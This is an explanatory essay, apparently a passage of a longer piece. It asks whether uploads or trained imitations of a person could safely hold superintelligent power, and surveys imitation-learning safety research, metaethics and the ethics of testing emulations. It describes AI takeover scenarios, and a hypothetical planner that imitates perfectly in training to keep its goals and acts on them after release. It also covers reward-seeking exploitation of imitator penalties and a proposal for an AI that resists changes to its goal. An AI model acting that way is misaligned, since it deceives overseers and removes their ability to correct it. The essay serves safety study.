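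These arguments are about the strictest standard, which compares the future with the best possible one. The philosopher William MacAskill once guessed that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. After weighing the considerations on both sides, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10%. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be vastly better than the world today, and its joy and freedom would be entirely real. If Alice's copy brought about such a future, Bob would have little to complain about.

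### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

Whether reflection should lead Alice and Bob to the same values depends partly on what moral claims are about. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes six positions, all of which he says he finds plausible. They have quite different consequences for someone living under Alice's copy.

| Dai's position | What happens when Alice reflects | What it means for Bob |
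|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to want it. | She finds these facts and acts on them. | He would agree with her in the end, and so might an AI. |
| There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind. | She balances them against her own wishes. | They share a moral core, but her quirks shape the rest. |
| There are no such facts, but there are right and wrong ways to turn a person's feelings into consistent preferences. | She may find the right answer for her, or miss it. | The right answer for him may be different. |
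| There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles in one place. | She reaches values that she can fairly call her own. | His may settle somewhere else. |
| Reflection doesn't settle, and depends on accidents such as a cup of coffee beforehand. | Several copies of her would end up in different places. | He gets whichever Alice chance produces. |
| There are no facts even about what is rational. | She has no agreed way to decide between her options. | He has nothing to appeal to if he thinks she chose badly. |

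The engineers' test from the last section, in which several duplicates of the copy think separately about the same facts in different orders, could help tell the fourth position from the fifth in Alice's case. It couldn't detect the third, because the duplicates might all make the same mistake.

In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Dai asked whether a plan should be based on one of these positions when philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to settle the matter in time. The post's author thought the fourth position was roughly right, but wasn't sure that one person's values always converge, and denied that the plan depended on it. Dai replied that if there are no correct values, even relative to a particular person, then not wanting to die is also badly defined. It isn't obvious, for example, whether life in a comfortable zoo run by an AI would count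 as success. The author answered that puzzles about survival don't make anybody drive recklessly.

Each of them seems to me right about a different standard. Hardly anyone needs a theory of ethics to want humanity not to be killed, and a copy of Alice that held any of Dai's first four positions could act on that wish. Aiming for the best possible future is much harder without knowing whether one exists. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* holds that we should currently be confused or uncertain about metaethics, since every proposal rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments. A copy that accepted this would put off deciding the fate of the galaxies for as long as it could.

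Even if the first position is true, Alice might not learn what is right, or might not care. Forethought warns that the correct morality, if there is one, would probably strike most of us as weird and even alien. People might then avoid learning about it, in case it made them act against their own interests. Or they might learn it and not care, just as many of us accept that we ought to give more to charity but aren't moved to do it.

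Forethought also describes two ways of wanting to do good, using an example person also called Alice. She may want to help the poor and believe that this is best, in which case she would keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, in which case she would stop helping them if something else turned out to be better. Only the second kind of person would follow a strange moral truth wherever it led, so the strictest standard seems to need that kind of Alice. The Alice whom her friends would trust with their children is mostly the first kind. She is also much safer if the strange moral truth turns out to be a mistake.

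## Can a sideload be trusted as far as an upload?

The worries about power, drift and reflection all assumed that the copy was Alice when it started. An upload has some claim to that, because it would meet new situations with a simulation of the same brain that dealt with her neighbours. A sideload's makers adjust a model until it gives Alice's answers in the situations they have recorded, but they can't learn from that process how it would answer in other situations.

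*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, mentions a program that learned to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program could still run to the right, because "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behavior during training. Alice's records may contain a similar ambiguity. Throughout her life, the kind thing to do has nearly always been what her friends would approve of, so a model could learn to do either and fit the records equally well.

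Game designers can fix the fault by moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels, but Alice's engineers can't make a similar fix because no records exist of Alice in a position where nobody could refuse her.

### The alien actress

A model trained on Alice's records might not have an ordinary mind, even though the records show an ordinary woman. Yudkowsky (2023) makes this argument about language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Engineers train these models to assign a higher probability to whatever word actually came next in a text.

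His argument starts from the difference between writing a text and predicting it, which can be much harder. Someone can write down a large number followed by its two prime factors by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a reader who sees only the large number has to factor it to predict the rest. Predicting what people say can be hard in the same way. Alice can easily make up a nonsense word, but a mind that gave that exact word a 20% chance beforehand would have to know an enormous amount about her. When she gets a date wrong, a good predictor has to know which wrong date she will choose.

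*Alignment as uploading with more steps* explains why simulating Alice isn't enough to predict her well. One run of a simulation produces one thing she might say, but training scores the model on the probability it gave to what she did say. To find that probability by simulation alone, the model would have to run her many times from different states of mind and keep only the runs that matched her words so far. If each of her last ten words had a one-in-ten chance, about one run in ten billion would match. A good predictor therefore needs a shortcut, such as inferring her thoughts from her words, which Alice never has to do because the thoughts are her own.

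So the system that predicts Alice best may be a different and more capable mind that plays her as an actress plays a part. Yudkowsky calls this mind alien because nothing in its training required it to think as people do. An actress can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and being drunk would only make it harder. Similarly, a system might predict what a kind woman would do without being kind itself. The engineers would then have given control of the world to that system instead of to a copy of Alice.

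Some of these claims are better supported than others. When criticized in the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that he meant the training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, which is hard to dispute. Another reader thought the post slid from that claim to one about what sort of mind the training produces. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls the argument sound, but its author isn't sure the actress would want anything beyond predicting well.

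Simplicia goes further and says that the actress's private state doesn't matter as long as she never leaves her role. She also says that predicting a thing sometimes amounts to doing it. For example, researchers trained small networks on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 5 makes 3, and the networks found a method that also worked on sums they had not seen. Doomimir answers that such sums have a single consistent solution and goodness doesn't. He adds that good behaviour so far proves little, because a con man will repay $5 in the hope that you will lend him more.

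The comparison to a con man is persuasive only if the actress already wants something, and the two of them disagree about whether she does. But Simplicia accepts that a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training, as the coin-collecting program did. A sideload of Alice could go wrong in that way even if it contained no actress.

### Making Alice easier to predict

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* tries to remove the actress's advantage. If the model's information fully determined Alice's choices, running an accurate simulation of her once would predict them perfectly, and extra cleverness would not help. The author therefore wants to make her as close to deterministic as possible to the model, by giving it recordings from her brain and body along with whatever she sees and hears.

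This could make the task too easy, because a model that saw her brain a moment before she spoke could learn to read off the decision she had just made without learning how she makes decisions. The recordings would therefore get more out of date as training went on, so that the model had to work out more of her thinking itself. The author also insists on training the model from scratch. If the engineers adapted a huge existing model and the other precautions failed, they might have something much cleverer than Alice from the outset. In the comments, the author doubts that an adapted model would behave like the person in new situations, and expects even less from one given only a written description.

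The author admits one large obstacle, which is that the model may have to predict Alice's surroundings as well as Alice. If her phone rings while the model is predicting her next sentence, what she says will depend on the caller, so the model must predict the caller too, and perhaps whatever made him call. That brings back the hard problem, and with it the advantage of a superhuman predictor. To avoid this, the engineers would have to keep Alice in a very carefully constructed environment and record everything outside her that affects her. The author doesn't know how difficult that would be. Such an environment would also make the data less useful, because the more the engineers control her surroundings, the less her life there resembles the one in which her friends came to trust her.

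A second problem with training from nothing is the lack of data. If Alice speaks 16,000 words a day for 40 years, she produces about 230 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. The brain recordings would have to make up the difference, and they have the same limits as the recordings needed for uploading. A sideload built this way would already be much of the way to being an upload.

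A sideload would also be expensive to run relative to its capabilities. The author guesses that this disadvantage compared with ordinary AI would grow with scale, so the plan works best if governments pause more dangerous research.

### Would an imitator try to take over?

Other work accepts that the imitation will be imperfect and asks whether it would be dangerous. The 2019 LessWrong post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed putting a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and files, and recording what they typed in response. Engineers would train a model to type what the group would have typed, stop the training when satisfied, and run many fast copies. These copies might then prevent anybody from building something worse.

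The AI researcher David Krueger objected that superhuman planning is probably simpler to describe than human planning, so an imitator might learn superhuman planning instead. The post's author answered that a learner would immediately discard that hypothesis, because nobody in the records takes over the world. Krueger thought this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because he was picturing a real neural network, and these often seem to learn in leaps. A network might learn that people plan ahead before it learns how lazily and cautiously they do it, and in between it would plan without human limits. The author's answer works best for an ideal learner that checks every hypothesis against all the data.

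Another commenter expected safe imitation to arrive too late, because an imitator has to copy people's quirks and errors as well as their reasoning, while a dangerous AI could ignore most of that and still learn enough to kill everyone. Companies have since built their most capable systems by first training them to predict human text, which weakens the objection. But those systems learned about people in general, and building an accurate model of Alice is still much harder.

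*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the fullest case that imitators would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts, and training strongly penalizes terrible imitations. The paper also replies to six published accounts of how imitators could cause extinction anyway, most of which involve something inside the imitator hijacking it.

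Yudkowsky gave one of the accounts that come closest to the actress. He argues that a model able to imitate people working out how to reach their goals must contain a planner, and that the planner may find that controlling humanity is the best way to reach any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner only produces a plan. While imitating a woman who wants to manufacture computers, it might work out which emails to send and what to buy, but nobody has shown that any part of the model would then act on the plan for purposes of its own.

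Another account adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In it, a planner inside the model realises that it is in training, imitates perfectly so that the engineers leave its goals alone, and acts on those goals once they release it. But some other part of the network must be doing the imitating, and the planner's only useful job during training is to approve that part's work. Cohen and Hutter argue that something simpler could do that job, so training should replace the planner. They grant that this argument isn't conclusive, because in some network designs the two parts could share the same machinery.

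Cohen and Hutter's main argument should reassure Alice's friends less than the paper's title suggests. It relies on the fact that people don't seize the world, but the sideload in the thought experiment has power that nobody can check, and there are no records of humans in that position for it to imitate. The other premise, that hardly anyone would accept extinction, still applies and counts in favour of survival. The paper doesn't cover whether the survivors would have a good life. Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They consider long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible a serious danger to humanity, and turning a sideload into a superintelligence might mean training it that way.

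### An imitator that asks

An imitator could also be built to detect when it can't reliably predict what Alice would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and prove that it behaves well under certain assumptions. It keeps a large collection of possible models of the person and, as it observes her, gives more weight to those that predict her well. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

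Suppose a friend asks Alice whether she likes his novel, and two models of her remain plausible. One gives a 90% probability that she will be honest and a 10% probability that she will be evasive. The other gives 70% and 30%. The imitator will be honest 70% of the time, be evasive 10% of the time, and ask the real Alice the remaining 20%. The more the models disagree, the more often it asks.

The three researchers tried this on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her for help about 487 times on average, or 1.5% of the time, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The researchers also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is still unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that the imitator asks for help less and less often over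 time.

The proof assumes that the true Alice is among the models, which the researchers say is unrealistic in many settings because a computer model will never match a person exactly. It also assumes that she remains available to answer questions, and that people react to the copy's actions exactly as they would to hers. The last assumption would fail immediately, because people would react differently to an all-powerful machine than to a person.

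The imitator also needs a well-chosen threshold, α, for how much support a model must have before the imitator takes it seriously. The chance that it ever wrongly drops the true model is at most

α / w,

where w is the weight that the true model had at the start. In the travel example, α was 10^−14. If all half a million models started out equal, the chance of ever dropping the right one was below one in 100 million. A model of a whole human mind would have a far smaller starting weight. If simpler models start with more weight, as in one scheme that the researchers suggest, and a program for Alice takes a million bits to write down, her w might be about 2^−1,000,000, and α would have to be smaller still. The guaranteed limit on how much the imitator asks grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so for Alice it would permit asking practically forever. Watching her for a long time first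 should help a good deal, as the researchers argue informally, but they give no figure for a real person.

Even if every assumption held, the proof would show only that the sideload does what Alice would do. In a situation Alice had never faced, the sideload would have to ask her, and her answer would also be a guess.

### Small doubts and strong incentives

An imitator that doesn't ask has to put some probability on everything Alice might conceivably do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this harmless-looking caution becomes dangerous when somebody tries to improve the imitator. Companies often train a language model in two stages, first to predict human text and then to earn a reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. The penalty is meant to keep the result human-like.

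Suppose that Alice would never read her neighbour's letters, but the imitator gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. A system that reads them one time in a thousand would match the imitator exactly and incur no penalty, even though Alice never reads them. Training for reward can also make the act more common. The penalty for making an event of probability p certain is ln(1/p) nats, which is only 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand act.

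The researchers prove a more general version for an idealised imitator that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones. Such an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations, and "get as much reward as possible" is simple to describe. The reward-seeking system can therefore wait for something unprecedented and then switch to that behaviour, incurring a modest penalty once. If the instruction to switch takes 100 bits to write down, the total penalty is at most about 69 nats, however long the system runs.

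More data hardly helps, because simple things that have never happened before keep happening. Nobody being able to refuse her any more would be a very simple change that Alice has never experienced, and it is the one her friends most need the sideload to handle well.

To see whether real models show anything similar, the researchers trained one to play a teacher talking to a student, using a language model called Mixtral as both the student and the imitator. The teacher earned more reward the more cheerful the student's replies were, and a silent student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum. With a penalty budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either and the teacher kept earning the neutral reward. With a budget of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000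 event certain, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

The experiment is small, and silence was simple for reasons particular to it, so the experiment didn't test whether the best ways of earning reward are simple in general. The theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can build. Even so, the two results together fit Alice's case closely. A sideload that its makers left alone would seldom act on its small doubts about her, but one that they pushed towards superhuman results might seek those doubts out. An upload would have fewer such doubts to exploit, because it runs a copy of the process by which Alice decides instead of estimating what she would do. Further training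 could still alter that process.

Cohen and colleagues recommend replacing the ordinary imitator with the kind that asks, which would never take an action that some plausible model of Alice rules out. Nobody yet knows how to build one at the scale of a modern language model. They expect it to be less capable, with "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible.

### How good are the sideloads that exist?

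People have been making crude sideloads for several years. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a model of its first author, Alexey Turchin, who writes about immortality and the risks of advanced AI. He wrote hundreds of pages of facts about himself, added diaries and chat logs, and put the most telling facts first. He then gave the collection to an existing language model, with some 30 rules for how to play him. When the model got something wrong, he added a fact or a rule and tried again.

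After about a month, he estimated that it answered 70% of questions about his life correctly and captured 20% of his style and personality. He rated its ability to produce original ideas he might have had as near zero. One test was to ask it for an interesting tweet and post it, and usually nobody responded. He also estimated that the model held about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 pages he could in principle write down from memory. These are one man's judgements of his own copy, so they are only a rough guide.

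The mistakes are more informative than the scores. The model made Turchin more aggressive and vulgar than he is, apparently because it fell back on stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. When questions got complicated, it sometimes dropped the role and answered like an ordinary AI assistant, using knowledge he doesn't have. It once traced his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten, an explanation he found logical but had never thought of. His instructions had told the model that it was a superintelligence able to model a person, so he had more or less asked for a different mind to play him. Turchin and Sitelew distinguish the sideload from the underlying AI that computes it, which may know much more than the person.

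A sideload can also write like a person without thinking like them. An undated grant proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund describes two sideloads of consenting people and a score for how closely each one's writing matches the person's own. Genuine text scores about 92, a language model simply told to play the person scores about 63, and the applicant's method scores 80 to 90. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran a stricter test with a model trained on the works of Daniel Dennett. They put the same questions to the model and to Dennett, then showed experts on his work his answer alongside four from the model. The experts picked Dennett's answer about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing.

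Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured opinions instead of style in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched the person's real answers 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers describe the model as 85% as accurate as the person. The model did worse on games in which people divide money or decide whether to trust a stranger, which are closer to the question about Alice. The 81% also matters for the plan to make Alice nearly deterministic. People are inconsistent even about their own opinions, so a model would need to know much more than what they have said.

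Later results were weaker. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models of them in 19 experiments, many of them on questions that the models had never seen. The models were right about 75% of the time, but so were models given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex and income. The correlation between a person's answers and their model's was only about 0.2. When most people would answer alike, a model can score well while capturing little of what sets one person apart, and Alice's friends chose her for the qualities that set her apart.

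### Decisions with no answer key

The Manifund proposal asks how often a sideload's judgement of a new decision agrees with the original's, and says that "nobody has this number". This is true of high-stakes decisions, but Park, Peng and their colleagues have measured something like it for surveys and small games. No published test shows what a sideload would do with power over other people's lives, let alone everybody's, in a position that its original has never held.

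The lack of a test is hard to fix, because researchers score a sideload by comparing it with the person, and here they have no behavior of Alice's to compare it with. Asking Alice what she would do is a poor substitute. The Swiss students' views on responsible leadership did not predict well how they behaved as leaders. A sideload trained on interviews with Alice would likewise learn mainly what she says about herself.

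That might be an advantage. People's letters and interviews leave out much of their worst behaviour, so a sideload of Alice could be kinder than she is. An upload would also copy any traits she has never had the chance to show. But a sideload has to fill the gaps in her records from other writing, and much of what has been written about people with absolute power concerns tyrants, real and fictional. Nobody knows whether it would act like the public Alice or like the tyrants. There is no record to check an upload's decisions against in such cases either, but its makers can at least compare the simulated neurons with real ones.

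Engineers could get some evidence by carefully choosing which records to hold back from training. They might train a sideload on Alice's life up to the age of thirty, then ask it how she behaved later, when she first managed other people or when she inherited money and her brother did not. If it got these wrong, nobody should trust it with anything larger. Correct answers would show that it can predict her behaviour after a modest change in circumstances, which existing tests barely examine.

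A sideload that passed might be good enough to advise rather than rule. The Manifund applicant imagines one that reviews the actions of other AI systems at machine speed, objects when the original would object, and refers the case to her when it is unsure. The living Alice could then correct the mistakes she heard about. The applicant points out that the systems under review might learn to manipulate the sideload. It would also be easier to fool than Alice on matters her records cover poorly.

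## Would many uploads, or people in ideal conditions, do better than one?

Nobody could refuse a superintelligent copy of Alice, whether its makers had scanned her brain or trained a model on her letters. Two proposals try to fix this while still relying on human values. One is to upload many people, so that the others can restrain anyone who goes bad. The other is to let an AI act on what people would conclude if they thought for a long time in safe and friendly surroundings.

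### A society of uploads

The LessWrong author who made the four claims about upload sufficiency and necessity doesn't want any single copy to rule. The author would like to live in a world of competing human emulations, and finds that more interesting than one run by a benevolent machine. If a few uploads turned out to be evil, the author expects the others to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

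Such a society would restore some of the checks that Alice's copy lost by becoming so powerful, such as friends who could catch it in a lie and colleagues who could quit. Bob's own copy could also speak for him, so Alice's would no longer have to guess what he wanted.

One commenter suggested that if engineers can train a network to imitate one person, they could instead train one to imitate everybody, and it would contain a compressed version of human values. The author replied that such a simulation has no values of its own. Somebody would first have to choose a voting rule and rules for how the simulated people talk to one another, and the result would depend on those choices. The commenter answered that using a separate network for each person brings a different risk, because some of the networks might take over as dictators. Both the merged network and a society of uploads would need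 a constitution, but the uploads could amend theirs.

Another commenter shared Karnofsky's worry about owners who abuse the emulations on their servers, and thought owners could do so without anyone finding out. A government could send inspectors, but the commenter thought democracies stay stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, which emulations on somebody else's server could not do. Over time, the commenter thought, the law would come to favor those who could still pressure the government. The commenter would expect the same in a country whose government had an army of autonomous drones.

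Workers without weapons have often won rights by striking, and uploads might do very valuable work. But an owner could delete the strikers and restart them from a state saved before the dispute. The restarted uploads would not know there had been a strike.

The author thought nobody could predict an emulation society in that much detail. Early uploads could shape its culture and laws, and people would put enormous effort into planning for it once uploading looked practical. The commenter still wanted a plan now, because large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and uploading would allow larger ones than ever. In a separate exchange with Wei Dai, the author conceded that our record is poor, since we have both animal cruelty laws and factory farms. A society that runs on computers might be easier for inspectors to monitor, but it could also contain far more victims.

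The author replies that biological people would do the planning and make the first rules. Many of them would own servers or be customers of the owners, and the early uploads would have only as much influence as these people allowed. Humanity might survive, and the future might be delightful for uploads who owned their hardware and hellish for those who didn't.

### Rivals that are not human

Uploads might also have to compete with minds that were not copied from people. The commenter who had met the amoral chief executive imagined two organisations. Organisation A uses only uploaded humans and has managed to keep sociopaths out. Organisation B builds minds from scratch. They can hold a million items in mind, compared with about seven for a person, and can split into several selves and merge again. B gives up resemblance to a human brain whenever this makes its minds cleverer. The commenter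 asked why B wouldn't win.

The author suggested several ways for A to win. Governments could ban B's methods. Uploads might learn to improve themselves almost as efficiently as B, in which case they would need only a modest head start. They might become clever enough to cooperate and take power away from companies altogether. Or a small team of early uploads could do something drastic that stopped B permanently.

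A head start lasts longer when the extra cost of running human minds is smaller. Suppose that A begins with 60% of the world's computing power and B with 40%. If A's hardware grows by 10% a year and B's by 15%, B overtakes A in about nine years. If B's grows by only 10.1%, it takes about 450 years. Since the author expects the extra cost to grow with scale, the nine-year case seems closer to what we should expect. In practice, B already has the head start, because the strongest AI systems are not copies of anyone.

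A ban would help, but the author thinks a long one is unlikely to hold, because it gets harder to enforce as computing power gets cheaper. The drastic action might work, but it would leave a few uploads that nobody could stop, which is what a society of uploads was meant to avoid.

### Five votes

Suppose that the uploads do keep the peace, and that five of them must vote on whether a new technology is safe. Each of them judges such questions rightly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

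10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on questions that people tend to get wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among five people is right about 32% of the time, and among 101 people only about 2%. Where most people share a prejudice, one thoughtful person may be a better judge than a crowd.

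Five copies of Alice gain little by voting. Fresh copies given the same evidence will mostly make the same mistakes, so their majority is right about 70% of the time, just as she is. Their judgement would become more independent if they spent centuries apart, but their values would drift apart too, and engineers would restart the copies from a saved state to prevent that drift.

People who are merely similar fall in between. Suppose five philosophers from the same circle always vote alike on half of all questions because they share blind spots, and judge the other half independently. If each is right 70% of the time on both halves, their majority will be right about 77% of the time. Adding more philosophers from the same circle would never raise this above 85%, about what five strangers would achieve if they judged every question independently.

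This is another reason, besides the complaint that they would not represent the public, not to fill the early batches of uploads with rationalists or skilled philosophers. Choosing people by lottery would answer that complaint and probably reduce the shared errors. The people chosen would be less skilled, but a majority vote of 101 independent people who are each right 55% of the time is correct about as often as a majority vote of five who are each right 70% of the time. The larger group would need twenty times as much computing power, though, and people drawn from one society would still share its prejudices.

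Uploads could also require unanimity. If each of five independent uploads had a 30% chance of approving a harmful plan, all five would approve it only about 0.24% of the time. But if each had a 70% chance of approving a good plan, all five would approve it only about 17% of the time. Unanimity would be a bad rule for running a hospital, but perhaps a good one for deciding on physics experiments that might kill everyone. Five identical copies of Alice would approve the harmful plan about 30% of the time, even under this rule.

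This arithmetic applies only to questions that have a right answer. When Alice and Bob disagree because they want different things, a vote shows only which of them has more supporters.

### What people would want if they knew more

An AI could try to work out what people would want if they were wiser, instead of asking them to vote as they are. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal of a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

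Working out what someone wants sometimes takes more than supplying a missing fact. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

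The AI would do this for everybody at once, asking what humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act only where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to imagine what someone would become alone in a padded cell, because other people's company is part of what makes someone nicer. Alice's copy, thinking by itself for centuries, would be rather like that person.

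Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI hesitate. Fred's future wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. They may contradict one another (muddle), as when Fred wants a banana only until he gets one. Or a wiser Fred may be so different that the present Fred couldn't understand him (distance). If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should stop and call its programmers, or shut down.

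The AI would also consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It would need less agreement to forbid something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Like the unanimity rule, this favours "no" because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken action, and we can often reverse it.

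Yudkowsky thinks people should not override what others say they want by guessing what they would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are bad at such guesses and too inclined to interfere in someone's life for that person's own good. He says different precautions apply to a genie, which is not human. Alice's copy would be a human with a genie's power, so it might have the same inclination to interfere and nobody to resist it.

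In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that the builders must not put their own values into the AI. That removes the need to find an Alice. But the builders would still decide how much a strong feeling counts against a large number of weak ones, and how far to extrapolate before they stop trusting the result.

### One person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a description of it. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his version was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

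As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains it, someone would make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal would be whatever the modeled person concludes. The post compares this to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. The AI could act without running the simulation, as long as it could make a good guess at the result.

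Whoever sets up the simulation makes moral choices that look technical. Hungry people are less generous, which suggests leaving hunger out. But someone who had never been hungry might care less about people who are, so perhaps the simulated person should feel hunger but avoid making decisions while hungry. Another choice is how long the simulation runs. The post predicts that choices like these will change the answer, and it favors Yudkowsky's proposal because it is more democratic. If Alice were the person simulated, Bob would again be living by one good person's considered values.

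Readers of Christiano's proposal found stranger problems. If the AI could learn the answer only by running the simulation in full, it might use up the universe's resources working out what to do with them. An AI that could influence the simulated person would also have a reason to steer them towards a goal that was easy to satisfy. To prevent this, one reader suggested running the simulation without any information from the AI.

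Christiano later worked on a version that relies on people living in the real world, because he feared that hypothetical people in very unfamiliar conditions might reach bad conclusions. In this version, AI systems protect people while they think, and each person can hand difficult decisions to a later, wiser self. The AI estimates what the people at the end of this chain would want and acts on that now.

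He noticed a flaw in this version too. People at the end might realise that something had gone badly wrong in their past but keep quiet about it. If they reported it, the AI would steer towards a different future, and they would never exist.

### Thinking in safe surroundings

Wei Dai's 2018 proposal combines idealised people with real ones. The idealised people are emulations living together in a familiar, supportive virtual world, where nobody powerful can manipulate them and no situation is too strange for their moral feelings to handle. The AI's final goal would be to act on the conclusions they would reach after full reflection. Running them for that long would take too much computing power, so Dai would give the AI a hint that it can start by learning from real humans. If propaganda or new technology later corrupted the real humans, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out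 the idealised people's conclusions directly and stop relying on the real ones.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that he would often trust people who are in a situation more than people who think about it from a comfortable distance. As Shah told it, the journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, then accepted an offer to be waterboarded and quickly changed his mind. Dai answered that the idealised people could also choose experiences like that once they had worked out how to do it safely, but nobody would force them to face strange situations before they were ready. Shah then withdrew the objection.

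Dai's answer works for an experience like waterboarding, which a volunteer can stop. It works less well when people learn from an experience because they can't escape it. Someone who lives in poverty for a month, knowing it will end, may learn little about being poor. Idealised people might therefore judge most things wisely but still underestimate what it is like to be trapped.

Participants in the discussion also worried that the idealised people might guess they were in a simulation and behave differently as a result, and that they might look after themselves instead of the real people whose lives their conclusions would govern.

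Dai also wanted the AI to resist any attempt to change its final goal, and to start protecting itself from the real humans early because they might become corrupted in ways it couldn't yet detect. This makes sense if the humans do become corrupted. But if the engineers had described the idealised people badly, nobody could correct the mistake, and the AI would be as hard to refuse as a lone copy of Alice.

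### What the precautions would do to an upload

Most ways to make an upload safe would be crimes if anyone did them to the original Alice. Bradley and Saad (2025) make this point in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* with a story about Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds in about 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. An average of the scans can't think coherently, so engineers adjust it for the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity until it can.

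Then they make her safe. They trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, and see whether she copies herself or kills her enemies. If she does something they dislike, they erase her memory, alter her and test her again. They make her feel fear or stress whenever she has an unwelcome thought, until she stops having such thoughts. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. Her copies go through about ten billion subjective years of further testing before the company puts her on general sale.

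Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and spies on her, confines her, stunts her abilities and exploits her labour. She also has no say in the laws and institutions that govern her. They think it may be possible to align such a mind ethically, but they would delay building one until somebody finds a way.

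Schwitzgebel, who tested the model of Dennett, has a good argument that OpenMind can't make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure: supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. A happy later copy also can't compensate one that the engineers deleted. OpenMind can't excuse itself by saying that a less scrupulous company would treat emulations worse, because if every company reasoned like that, they would create the race they were using as an excuse. Emma's consent doesn't justify the harm either, because much of it comes before she is able to consent, and she can't give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her.

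The argument from consent is weaker in Alice's case. She exists before the scan, and a faithful copy of her would be coherent from the start, so it could skip the millions of years of adjustment. She could agree beforehand that her copy might face tests without warning, much as volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. But volunteers can leave a drug trial. If the copy's makers refused to let it leave, they would be imprisoning it because of a promise Alice made, and if they always let it leave, they couldn't contain a copy that had gone bad.

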